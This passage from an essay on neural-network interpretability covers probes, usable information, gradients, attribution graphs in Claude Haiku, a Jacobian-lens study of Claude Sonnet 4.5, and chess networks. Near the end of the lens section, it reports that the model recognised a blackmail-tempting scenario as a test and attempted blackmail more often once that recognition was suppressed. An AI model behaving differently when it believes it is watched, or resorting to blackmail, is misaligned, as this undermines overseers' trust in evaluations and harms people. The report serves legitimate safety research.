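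Pimentel and colleagues object that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly, even though knowing a language involves a lot of memory. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74 per cent on random tags but appeared to be the most selective on another test. The paper questions whether random labels ensure that the score comes from the probe alone.

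High selectivity doesn't show that the network computed the answer, because the probe may have computed it using a simple rule. Random tags test only whether a probe can memorise. A probe too small to memorise thousands of them may still have room for the single hidden unit in the example above.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the reader's limits into the definition of information. Let V be the set of predictors that the reader can use, which must include the option of ignoring the activations. Each predictor assigns probabilities to the possible labels, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest it can achieve without seeing X. The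 usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, it can violate the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which in Shannon's sense carries all the information in the original, but almost none that a reader without the key can use. Decrypting the message increases the usable information.

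In the example with a and b, suppose that all four combinations are equally likely and that V contains only linear probes. The best linear probe on the inputs gives each answer a probability of one half, so the inputs have zero bits of usable information about the label, while the next layer has one bit. Mutual information is one bit in both places, so it does not reflect the change.

V-information quantifies Kirsh's idea that how explicit information is depends on the reader and on how much computation that reader needs to extract it. If V contains only what the network's next layer can compute in one step, then I_V measures how explicit the label is for that network. A researcher can also enlarge V in stages to see how much computation it takes to extract the label. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, report that neuroscientists often use "explicit" similarly, for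 information that one plausible further stage of processing can access. They point out that the retina's signals contain an object's identity but need much more processing before a simple decoder can read it. A person's own brain has the decoder needed, so in a loose sense the retina represents the object for that person, much as an encrypted file represents its contents for whoever has the key.

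Changing V doesn't help recover a constant rule from activations. Xu and colleagues show that usable information is zero whenever the label and the activations are independent, and a constant label is independent of everything. The rule can still leave an indirect trace in the activations, because the weights raised the usable information from zero to one bit between the two layers.

But such a rise is weak evidence that the network has *learned* anything about the label, because many other hidden units would have produced it too. For instance, with h′ = max(0, a − b), the label equals b − a + 2h′. An untrained layer with random weights could easily contain a unit that works just as well.

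Even when information is usable, the network may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. This improves on probing, but the problem of the overly strong probe can return if experimenters search too freely for what to change. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues studied experiments that look for a hypothesised algorithm inside a network. The experimenter fits a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, swaps the value of a variable between two inputs, and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network matches every algorithm if the map can be any invertible function. In one experiment, the fitted maps reached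 a perfect score on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

They note that the problem doesn't arise in this form if the maps must be linear. But *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that some linear maps can still pick out spurious pathways, such as one through which the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

### What a gradient contains

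Gradients carry information that no single set of activations has. Take a network with one hidden layer, y = W₂·σ(W₁·x + b₁), where σ is ReLU. The gradient of its output with respect to its input is

W₂·D(x)·W₁,

where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that is active on the input x and a 0 for each that is not. A deeper network of the same kind has a longer product, W_L·D_{L−1}(x)·…·D₁(x)·W₁. The input affects this product only by switching units on and off, and the numbers that get multiplied are weights.

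The zeros in D(x) remove the weights of every inactive unit. Consider

y = 3·max(0, u − v) + 5·max(0, v − u).

At u = 2 and v = 1, only the first unit is active, and the gradient is 3 for u and −3 for v. At u = 1 and v = 2, only the second is active, and the gradient is −5 for u and 5 for v. Neither gradient depends on the inactive unit, so an attribution study that only uses inputs with u above v will never find the 5. Such a study needs at least one input that activates each unit, and in a large model nobody may know which inputs those are.

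Even on the active path, the gradient gives only the product of the weights. It would be the same if the first term were max(0, 3u − 3v), with the 3 moved to the input side of the hidden unit. The gradient of the output with respect to the hidden unit would distinguish the two cases. Attribution scores that multiply the gradient by the activation lose a little more, because a contribution of 6 could come from a weight of 3 and an activation of 2, or from a weight of 2 and an activation of 3. If the activation was recorded, it can be divided out.

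Transformers are more complicated. Many use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so nearly inactive units still contribute slightly to the gradient. In attention layers, the gradient also reflects how the attention pattern would shift, which depends on both the activations and the weights.

### From states to transitions

Activations can reveal weights without any gradients if a researcher records them on both sides of a layer. Suppose a linear layer without a bias turns (1, 1) into (2, 3) and (1, −1) into (2, −3). Write its unknown matrix as

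W = [[p, q], [r, s]],

with the first row computing the first output. The two observations give p + q = 2 and p − q = 2, so p = 2 and q = 0. They also give r + s = 3 and r − s = −3, so r = 0 and s = 3. The matrix must be diagonal with entries 2 and 3. The layer doubles its first input and triples its second, and nobody had to open the network to find this out.

The same method works for larger layers. If the columns of X are input vectors of length d, and the columns of Y are the layer's corresponding outputs, then Y = W·X. When X consists of d linearly independent input vectors, it has an inverse, and W = Y·X⁻¹. A bias requires one more input vector. If a ReLU follows and the researcher can record only its output, the equations for a hidden unit have to come from inputs on which that unit is active.

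Recovering what a layer does from its activations requires both its inputs and its outputs. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are compatible with any matrix, and the outputs (2, 3) and (2, −3) could have come from many combinations of inputs and weights. A probe or sparse autoencoder trained on only one of these sets cannot recover the fact that the matrix doubles the first coordinate and triples the second. A transcoder is trained on both, which gives it an advantage for studying tacit knowledge, even if it only approximates the layer.

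The inputs must also be varied enough. If the layer only ever receives multiples of (1, 1), the researcher learns only that p + q = 2 and r + s = 3. Two networks could have the matrices [[2, 0], [0, 3]] and [[0, 2], [3, 0]] at this layer and agree on every recorded input, but the first would turn (1, −1) into (2, −3) and the second would turn it into (−2, 3).

Activations on both sides of a layer can therefore contain everything that the layer's weights contain, provided that the inputs cover enough cases. What a researcher can recover from activations depends on whether they read single states or transitions, and on which inputs they have sampled. Reading the weights removes the dependence on sampling in principle, since the weights fix the transition for every input. A researcher who recovers a weight matrix from activations must still interpret it, just like someone who was given the weights.

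### "Activation space interpretability may be doomed"

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, make a related criticism of work that decomposes the activations of individual layers in isolation, using tools such as sparse autoencoders or principal component analysis (which finds the directions along which activations vary most). They argue that these tools are likely to find features of the *activations*, which help describe the activations' statistical structure, instead of features of the *model*, which the model uses in its computations.

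One reason is that activations inherit structure from the data. Suppose a network's inputs are pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. An analyst who studies its activations will find the curve and may think the network has learned it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated interpretability scores fail to separate trained transformers from random ones, which is consistent with this worry because the random ones have learned nothing.

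A sparse autoencoder may also divide up real structure in the wrong places. It might cover a curve in activation space with 500 directions, each for a short segment, while the network uses 100, closely spaced only where later layers need precision. Because training penalises dictionary activity, the dictionary may also list coloured shapes by combination, with a single entry for "red square" instead of separate colour and shape entries that would both have to be active. The activations are the same whichever way later layers read them, so they can't show which description matches the network.

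Their last example is a layer that uses ten ReLU units to approximate x². The output depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of hidden activations. That direction is set by the output weights alone, so a decomposition of the hidden activations will probably miss it. In a network this small, one could find it by looking at the output weights. But Chughtai and Bushnaq also imagine a layer with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, each spread over ten neurons. The average neuron would then take part in 20 functions, and the directions that matter would be much harder to pick out.

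A reader pointed out that gradients solve the small version of the problem. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden activations, so its gradient with respect to them is the vector of output weights on every input. Chughtai and Bushnaq had already recommended adding gradients, activations from several layers, or the weights themselves.

Several other readers defended the study of activations, saying that experimenters can already test a feature by changing it and watching the output, which would show that the network doesn't use the curve. This is a good way to check a feature someone has found, but it doesn't find the right one. Another commenter noted that a direction that is only close to the one the network uses would also pass the test.

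One critic argued that the network doesn't use human concepts, so "red square" is as fair a translation as "red" and "square", and we can see how the pieces combine by studying later computation. The reply was that individual neurons also describe the activations completely, and more faithfully than a sparse autoencoder does. If we can work out the rest from later computation, we could have started from the neurons, so the decomposition has not achieved its purpose. This reply seems right if the aim is to explain how a network works. It is weaker if someone only wants to know which concepts are present, because a list of neuron values doesn't show that.

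The response also described the examples as inconclusive, which is why the title says "may be". They show that activations from one layer don't determine the right description, but they don't show how often sparse autoencoders go wrong in practice. One critic doubted that artefacts like those in the x² example are common in real models. Another exchange was about transcoders, which may learn separate features for parts of a curve that the network ignores, even when a layer merely rotates its input. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that basic transcoders share several of the problems.

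### What the weights leave open

Weights are also ambiguous, since swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves every output the same. Ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, each giving different weight matrices for the same function. With ReLU, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also preserves the function, as in the price network.

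If nothing nonlinear lies between two matrices A and B, the network depends only on their product B·A. This gives even more freedom to change the weights without changing the output, because A can be replaced with M·A and B with B·M⁻¹ for any invertible matrix M. This is one reason to read attention heads through products such as W_O·W_V. The final layer of a language model has the same freedom. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that a model's output probabilities determine its last hidden state only up to multiplication by a matrix.

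Networks that differ only by these symmetries compute the same function, so the symmetries don't hide any behaviour. But because of them, a single weight means little by itself, and a program trained to read weights has to give the same answer for equivalent networks. Activations have the same problem, since a probe fitted to one network would fail on a copy with its neurons in a different order.

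Shared neurons are a more serious obstacle. When a neuron takes part in 20 functions, its weights serve all 20 at once, and there are many ways to divide them up. Even the diagonal matrix recovered above has more than one natural division:

[[2, 0], [0, 3]] = [[2, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [0, 3]]
= [[1, 1], [1.5, 1.5]] + [[1, −1], [−1.5, 1.5]].

If the layer's inputs are always multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first division is better because only one part does anything on each input. If they are always multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), the second is better for the same reason. The matrix is the same in both cases, so the better division depends on which inputs occur. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) makes this point about large models and uses activations to constrain how it splits the weights.

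Even a perfect division might not reveal all of a network's behaviours, because under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient method can be guaranteed to find them all from the weights.

As with the price network, the weights also don't specify what the inputs stand for. A commenter on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post noted that this matters for safety, since someone could know all the weights of a classifier that separates A from B without knowing whether it was safe to use. Language models are easier to interpret here because each row of the embedding table belongs to a known token. But connecting weights deep inside the model with those tokens takes further work, and using activations on real text is often the most practical way.

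## What activation studies of language models have found

Studies of language models' activations have mostly found explicit content, such as facts, plans and intermediate results that a model represents while it processes a prompt. Much of this content never appears in the output. Researchers have recovered far less tacit knowledge. The best example so far is a study of how a model adds two numbers, which succeeded because it traced how some activations produce others.

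### Answers a model recognises but doesn't give

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models know more facts than they express. They tested three open models with seven to nine billion weights each (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they collected the model's default answer and 1,000 random samples, and added the correct answer if it was missing. Another language model then marked each answer right or wrong.

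The researchers measured knowledge by how often a scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A question with two correct and four incorrect candidates has eight such pairs, so a method that prefers the correct answer in five of them gets 5/8. Three of the scoring methods used only the model's output: the probability it gave to the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The fourth was a linear probe on the model's activations as it processed the question and a candidate answer. The researchers trained this probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

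The probe beat all three output-based methods for every model and type of question. On average it scored 40 per cent higher than the best of them, with a gap of 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. These percentages are relative differences between scores (a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40 per cent), not the share of a model's knowledge that is hidden.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. It never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, and when prompted to judge the candidates, it rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally likely to be correct. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones. In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model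 had never generated it. The figure was 7.2 per cent when the model also had to give the correct answer a probability below 0.01.

The probe was still wrong most of the time. The models' default answers were correct for 21.2 per cent of questions, and using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised this to 23.7 per cent. Even when the candidates always included the correct answer, the probe selected it for only 32 per cent of questions.

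Gekhman and colleagues describe the hidden facts as knowledge that models encode in their parameters, but their probe reads activations after the model has processed a candidate answer. A weighted sum of those activations is enough to identify "Volvo Buses" as a better answer than "BMW". The knowledge is therefore explicit at that point, but unexpressed, because the model doesn't give the answer. While the model is composing its own answer, its activations may not code "Volvo Buses" at all. The knowledge would then be only potentially explicit, becoming explicit when the model is given the answer as input. None of this is evidence of tacit knowledge, which is not coded in any activation.

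The size of the gap also depends on how one questions the model. Under the study's definition, knowledge is hidden only if the probe beats every possible output-based method, but the researchers tried only three. Asking the model whether an answer was correct worked better than the other two throughout, which largely explains why Llama's gap is small. A better way of asking might shrink the gap further.

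### Building an attribution graph

A probe can't show how a model reached a result. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which are meant to show this. Each graph maps the steps from one prompt to one output token. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried the method on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied it to a wider range of Haiku's behaviour.

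They begin by training a *cross-layer* transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP, but a feature in the cross-layer kind reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features there have the activations

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ)·x(ℓ)),

where JumpReLU gives zero until its input passes a threshold. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from that layer's features and all earlier ones:

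ŷ(ℓ) = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec(k→ℓ)·a(k).

Training penalises both the difference between this estimate and the real output and the amount of feature activity. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a *replacement model*, which keeps the original attention layers. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases. (The researchers used only cases that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, to leave out trivial ones.)

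That isn't accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so they adjust the replacement for each prompt. They fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the original model's values, and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer as an error term. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

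With everything else fixed, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of earlier activations. The graph has a node for every active feature, prompt token, error term and likely output token. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the strength

A_{s→t} = a_s·w_{s→t},

where a_s is the activation of s on this prompt and w_{s→t} is the weight that connects it to t. The edges into t add up to its input. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph, typically removing nine tenths of the nodes at the cost of about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. They then group related features by hand, and test the result by suppressing or boosting those groups in the original model.

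Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". There is also a more direct path from Dallas to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the activations represent Texas and later steps use that representation, so it is explicit. The graph shows the step from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin" as a set of edges, whose strengths depend partly on weights.

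Part of w_{s→t} is the same for every prompt. It is the inner product of what s writes into the residual stream before t's layer and what t reads from it:

V_st = (Σ_ℓ W_dec,s(ℓ))·W_enc,t,

where the sum runs over the layers from s up to the one before t. Ameisen and colleagues call this a virtual weight. The rest of w_{s→t} passes through attention heads and varies with the attention pattern. Virtual weights are the part of the method most relevant to tacit knowledge, since they describe how one feature affects another on any input.

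Most virtual weights between features mean very little. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost any two have some virtual weight between them, even if no text ever activates both. When the researchers listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many were to features for unrelated concepts. They got a more sensible list by multiplying the weight between each pair of features s and t by E[a_s·a_t]/E[a_t], which is large when s tends to be active together with t. But with this correction, the ranking of the weights depends on activations on sampled text. The correction also hides inhibition, because if one feature always silences another, the two are never active together and the product is zero.

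### Adding 36 and 59

The researchers had more success with virtual weights in arithmetic, where they could run every relevant input. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's features pick out the last digit of each number, its exact value and its approximate size. These feed several parallel paths. In one, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5. In another, features for the approximate sizes produce an estimate of about 92. A third path has intermediate precision, and together the paths give 95.

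The combination features are there for a mathematical reason. Suppose a feature receives the two numbers x and y separately, so that its input has the form p(x) + q(y). Then

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)].

A model can't get from two separate numbers to their sum in a single step if a feature is active only when the numbers' separate contributions add up to more than a threshold. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same combined total of contributions, so at least one of them would also be above the threshold, and the feature would be wrongly active on it. The combination features solve this by working as entries in a lookup table that links pairs of numbers to their sums.

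Interventions in Haiku mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size largely intact, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

To find out whether the same steps occur in other sums, the researchers examined the virtual weights between features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of these connections made sense. For example, features for sums ending in 5 received input from features for the combinations 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

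Virtual weights, which describe the connections between a model's features, recover some tacit knowledge. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, its activations represent that one number ends in 6, that the other ends in 9 and that the sum ends in 5. No activation needs to represent the rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The model follows this rule because of the connection between the features for these digits, and the virtual weight describes that connection for every problem.

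But the study found many small rules. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the model uses several rough methods at once, and that almost none of its features represent the full answer until the last few layers. Davies requires a single mechanism behind every transition that fits a rule. By that standard, each table entry could count as a piece of tacit knowledge, while "it knows how to add" would only summarize their combined effect, much like "it wants its queen out early". The virtual weights also belong to the transcoder, so whether they describe Haiku's own weights depends on how faithfully the transcoder imitates Haiku.

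Even for addition, the researchers made mistakes when they labelled features from samples of ordinary text. For example, they thought the feature for the combination 6 + 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5, because such a sum usually followed it. They found the mistake by plotting the feature's activity over the whole set of addition problems. The mistake matters for tacit knowledge because it confuses the condition of a rule with its result. For most of what language models do, researchers can't check labels this way because nobody can list every input.

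Lindsey and colleagues also report that when they asked Haiku how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one. The model apparently uses a different procedure from the one it described. The graph is incomplete, so carrying may still play some part, but the apparent mismatch is a good reason not to treat a model's account of its method as a reading of its tacit knowledge.

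### What the graphs leave out

Addition is an unusually good case, since Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found that Haiku often plans a rhyme before writing the line that ends in it, with features for words such as "rabbit" already active at the line break. Haiku therefore represents the planned word explicitly before writing it. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they couldn't tell whether Haiku hadn't planned rhymes in the rest or the transcoder had missed them.

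Reconstruction error accounts for some of what is missing. The largest transcoders had a normalised error of about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku. In a graph, error terms influence other nodes but have no inputs, so a path traced backwards stops when it reaches one. In one test, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

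A more basic limit for finding tacit rules is that the graph takes the attention pattern as fixed. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph attributes this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. The likely reason is a rule built into the attention heads, something like "find the last place where this word occurred and copy what came next", which is a good candidate for a rule that is tacit on every input. Older methods could explain this behaviour in two-layer models. The graph has the same gap for multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku picks option B, 1945, and the graph shows features that mark B as correct but not how the model worked that out.

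Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when the subject of a question is familiar. To explain why Haiku made up an answer, a researcher may need to know why those features were inactive. Comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" can reveal them, but the researcher must first think to make that comparison.

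Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the adjusted replacement predicts the effects of disturbing the original. One layer after the disturbance, the directions of change in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. The normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and it grew considerably over later layers. Some of the differences come from the transcoder's design. On a prompt about capitals, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over many layers. The cross-layer version compressed this into features at the first layer. That makes the graph easier to read, but inaccurate if the features also reinforce each other over many layers in the original model.

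### What a model can report

Haiku's account of its addition raises the question of which internal contents a model can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks on other Claude models. They introduced a tool they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. At each layer ℓ it uses a matrix of average gradients,

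J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's residual stream at the same or a later token. The average runs over tokens and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the unembedding gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A high score means that the activation tends, across many contexts, to make the model say that word now or later. Each word thus has a direction at each layer. The researchers call the activations that one can build from a small number of these directions, usually 25 at most, the J-space.

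In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", that word scored highly on the lens, and when the researchers swapped its direction for the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely outputs in 88 per cent of trials. The researchers then split the model's representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it worked in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

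The same directions carry unspoken steps of reasoning. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such prompts, the replacement produced the intended answer in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5. The researchers also tested whether many operations can use the same direction, for instance whether replacing "France" with "China" changes the capital, the language and the continent. This succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the replacement. Failures were most common where the original word had scored weakly on the lens.

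These contents are explicit by a demanding standard, because later parts of the model demonstrably use them. The weights also seem to amplify them selectively. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified J-lens directions about ten times as much as random ones, which is the kind of reading mechanism that Dennett's definition requires.

The tasks that the exchange did not affect are more revealing about tacit knowledge. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The lens showed "Spanish" in all these tasks, so its presence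 alone would have suggested that the model used it in each of them.

A second experiment used a passage with lines of a fixed width. When the model continued the passage, it broke lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties had no effect. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, the lens showed numbers, and the same replacement changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

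Gurnee and colleagues list the length of a line among the things that activations encode, and they think the model uses the same information in both tasks. If so, the model's knowledge of the length was explicit even before anyone asked for it, but in a form that the model couldn't report. Steiner drew this distinction between coding a content and being able to report it. The rule that uses the length, such as "start a new line if the next word won't fit", may be tacit. The J-lens can't distinguish a tacit rule from explicit content that the model can't put into words, because neither appears on it.

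The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. At the highest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. According to Anthropic's summary, the model could also still use correct grammar and recall simple facts. The intact grammar fits the suggestion that models follow grammatical rules tacitly, but doesn't establish it, because the J-space never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance in the activations, and the rest could encode the rules in some other form.

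The J-lens also picks up plenty of content that the model doesn't express. The researchers began some of Sonnet 4.5's replies with an option that it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" then scored highly on the lens, yet the model went on to defend the option in 88 per cent of cases. In another experiment, they gave it a scenario designed to tempt it into blackmail. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared on the lens before it had written anything. When the researchers removed the directions for these words, the share of runs in which the model said that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. The researchers don't claim that searching the J-space would find every dangerous plan, since a well-practised behaviour might bypass that space, as line-breaking does.

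The tool also cannot name concepts that take more than one token. Some of its readings make no sense to the researchers, and it shows almost nothing in the first third of the layers. The researchers don't know whether those layers really lack reportable content, or what brings a content into the J-space when a question requires it.

### Models that describe activations

A list of words doesn't show how the concepts are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might all score highly even if the model hasn't connected them. Several newer methods therefore produce whole sentences. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish three kinds. One inserts an activation into a prompt and has the model describe it. Another trains a model to answer questions about activations. The third, a natural-language autoencoder, turns an activation into text and then reconstructs the activation from that text alone. They note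 that such methods can express relations and longer concepts that the J-lens can't, but require much more computation and may confabulate, describing things that the activation doesn't contain.

Language models can sometimes report on their own activations without being trained to do so. When researchers added a concept's J-lens direction to the activations on a user's message and asked Sonnet 4.5 whether it had detected an implanted thought, it named the concept in 54 per cent of trials. Disabling the 1 per cent of attention heads that best relay J-space content cut the rate to 9 per cent, so the reports depended on information from the altered activations.

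Confabulation is a more serious form of the problem with powerful probes, because the describer is itself a language model that has a lot of knowledge. If an activation represents only "Michael Jordan", the describer might write that it is about a basketball player, which is true of Jordan but may come from the describer's own weights. Ameisen and colleagues found separate features for Jordan and for basketball when their 18-layer model completed a sentence about his sport, so a description like this could suggest that a model had already got from Jordan to basketball when it hadn't. An autoencoder partly guards against this, because its text must contain enough information to rebuild the activation, but the part that rebuilds it could learn to ignore a false sentence.

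Even a perfectly accurate description of a single activation would leave out the rules that the activation doesn't encode. For 36 + 59, the description could mention the 6, the 9 and a sum ending in 5. Any explanation of how the model gets from the 6 and the 9 to that 5 would have to come from the describer's own knowledge of arithmetic, and it might well mention carrying the one.

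## What game-playing networks show

In a board game or a puzzle, researchers can list the rules a network should follow and say what the right plan would have been, which nobody can do for most of what a language model does. The rules are fixed, chess programs can work out the best line of play in many positions, and researchers can observe the network's next move. They can therefore easily label activations for a probe and predict what should happen after they change an activation or a weight. A network that learned only by playing was also not trained on text about its game, so nobody can mistake a memorised statement of the rules for the knowledge that guides its moves.

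### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing how people play. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) still found that linear probes could predict many human chess concepts from its network's activations, including whether a player has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop), the mobility of the pieces and the overall evaluation of a position. The labels came from formulas for these concepts in conventional chess programs. The probes predicted many concepts more accurately from the activations than from the network's input, which suggests that the network had computed something relevant to them. But the predictions were incomplete, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probing shows only a correlation. These probes also could not detect how a knight moves, because that is the same in every position,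 as with the price network's rate.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked instead for concepts that human players lacked. Unknown concepts have no labels, so the researchers drew on AlphaZero's search as well as its network. For each concept, they looked for a direction in activation space that met a set of constraints while minimising the sum of its entries' absolute values, which favours directions that involve few neurons. The constraints could cover a sequence of positions, so a direction could represent the idea behind a plan. They kept only directions that contained information absent from human games and that another AI system could learn to use.

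They then showed example positions to four leading grandmasters. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying the examples than before. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue on the king's side, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. The study shows that some top players can learn such concepts, but four participants are too few to estimate how many could.

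The result bears on Smith's claim that when AlphaZero chooses a move by a deep search, its reasons may not be represented in any part smaller than the whole system. At least some of what the search favours seems to correspond to a direction in the network's activations. But nobody read a reason from that direction; the grandmasters saw positions and moves and had to work out the ideas themselves. Their comments suggested that they understood AlphaZero's plans, but a player can also learn a pattern from examples without being able to state it. So the teaching may have passed on some tacit knowledge without making it explicit.

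### A future move inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its policy network, which proposes moves, plays well even without search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether this network looks ahead to future moves within a single forward pass. The version they studied is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every activation belongs to a particular square.

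They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a smaller version of it did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. A probe on the activations predicted White's second move, the rook move in this example, with 92 per cent accuracy. On a copy of the network with random weights, the same kind of probe reached 15 per cent.

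The network also uses this information. The researchers patched in activations from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the second move would land reduced the network's preference for the correct first move enough to lower a 50 per cent probability to 13 per cent. On average, the largest effect from any of the less relevant squares would have lowered it only to 37 per cent. In layer 12, they found an attention head that carries information from the landing square of the second move to that of the first. Setting one entry of its attention pattern to zero would have lowered a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. This had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together. The future move is therefore explicit in these positions, since the activations code it and later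 layers depend on it.

Leela also provides some evidence about how a network can encode a knight's moves. Jenner and colleagues found that 22 of its 360 attention heads have attention patterns that closely resemble knight moves, while 27 resemble bishop moves and 29 resemble rook moves. In puzzles with longer solutions, they blocked the heads for the piece making the second move from carrying information out of the square where it would land. This greatly weakened Leela's preference for the correct first move in 60 per cent of the puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

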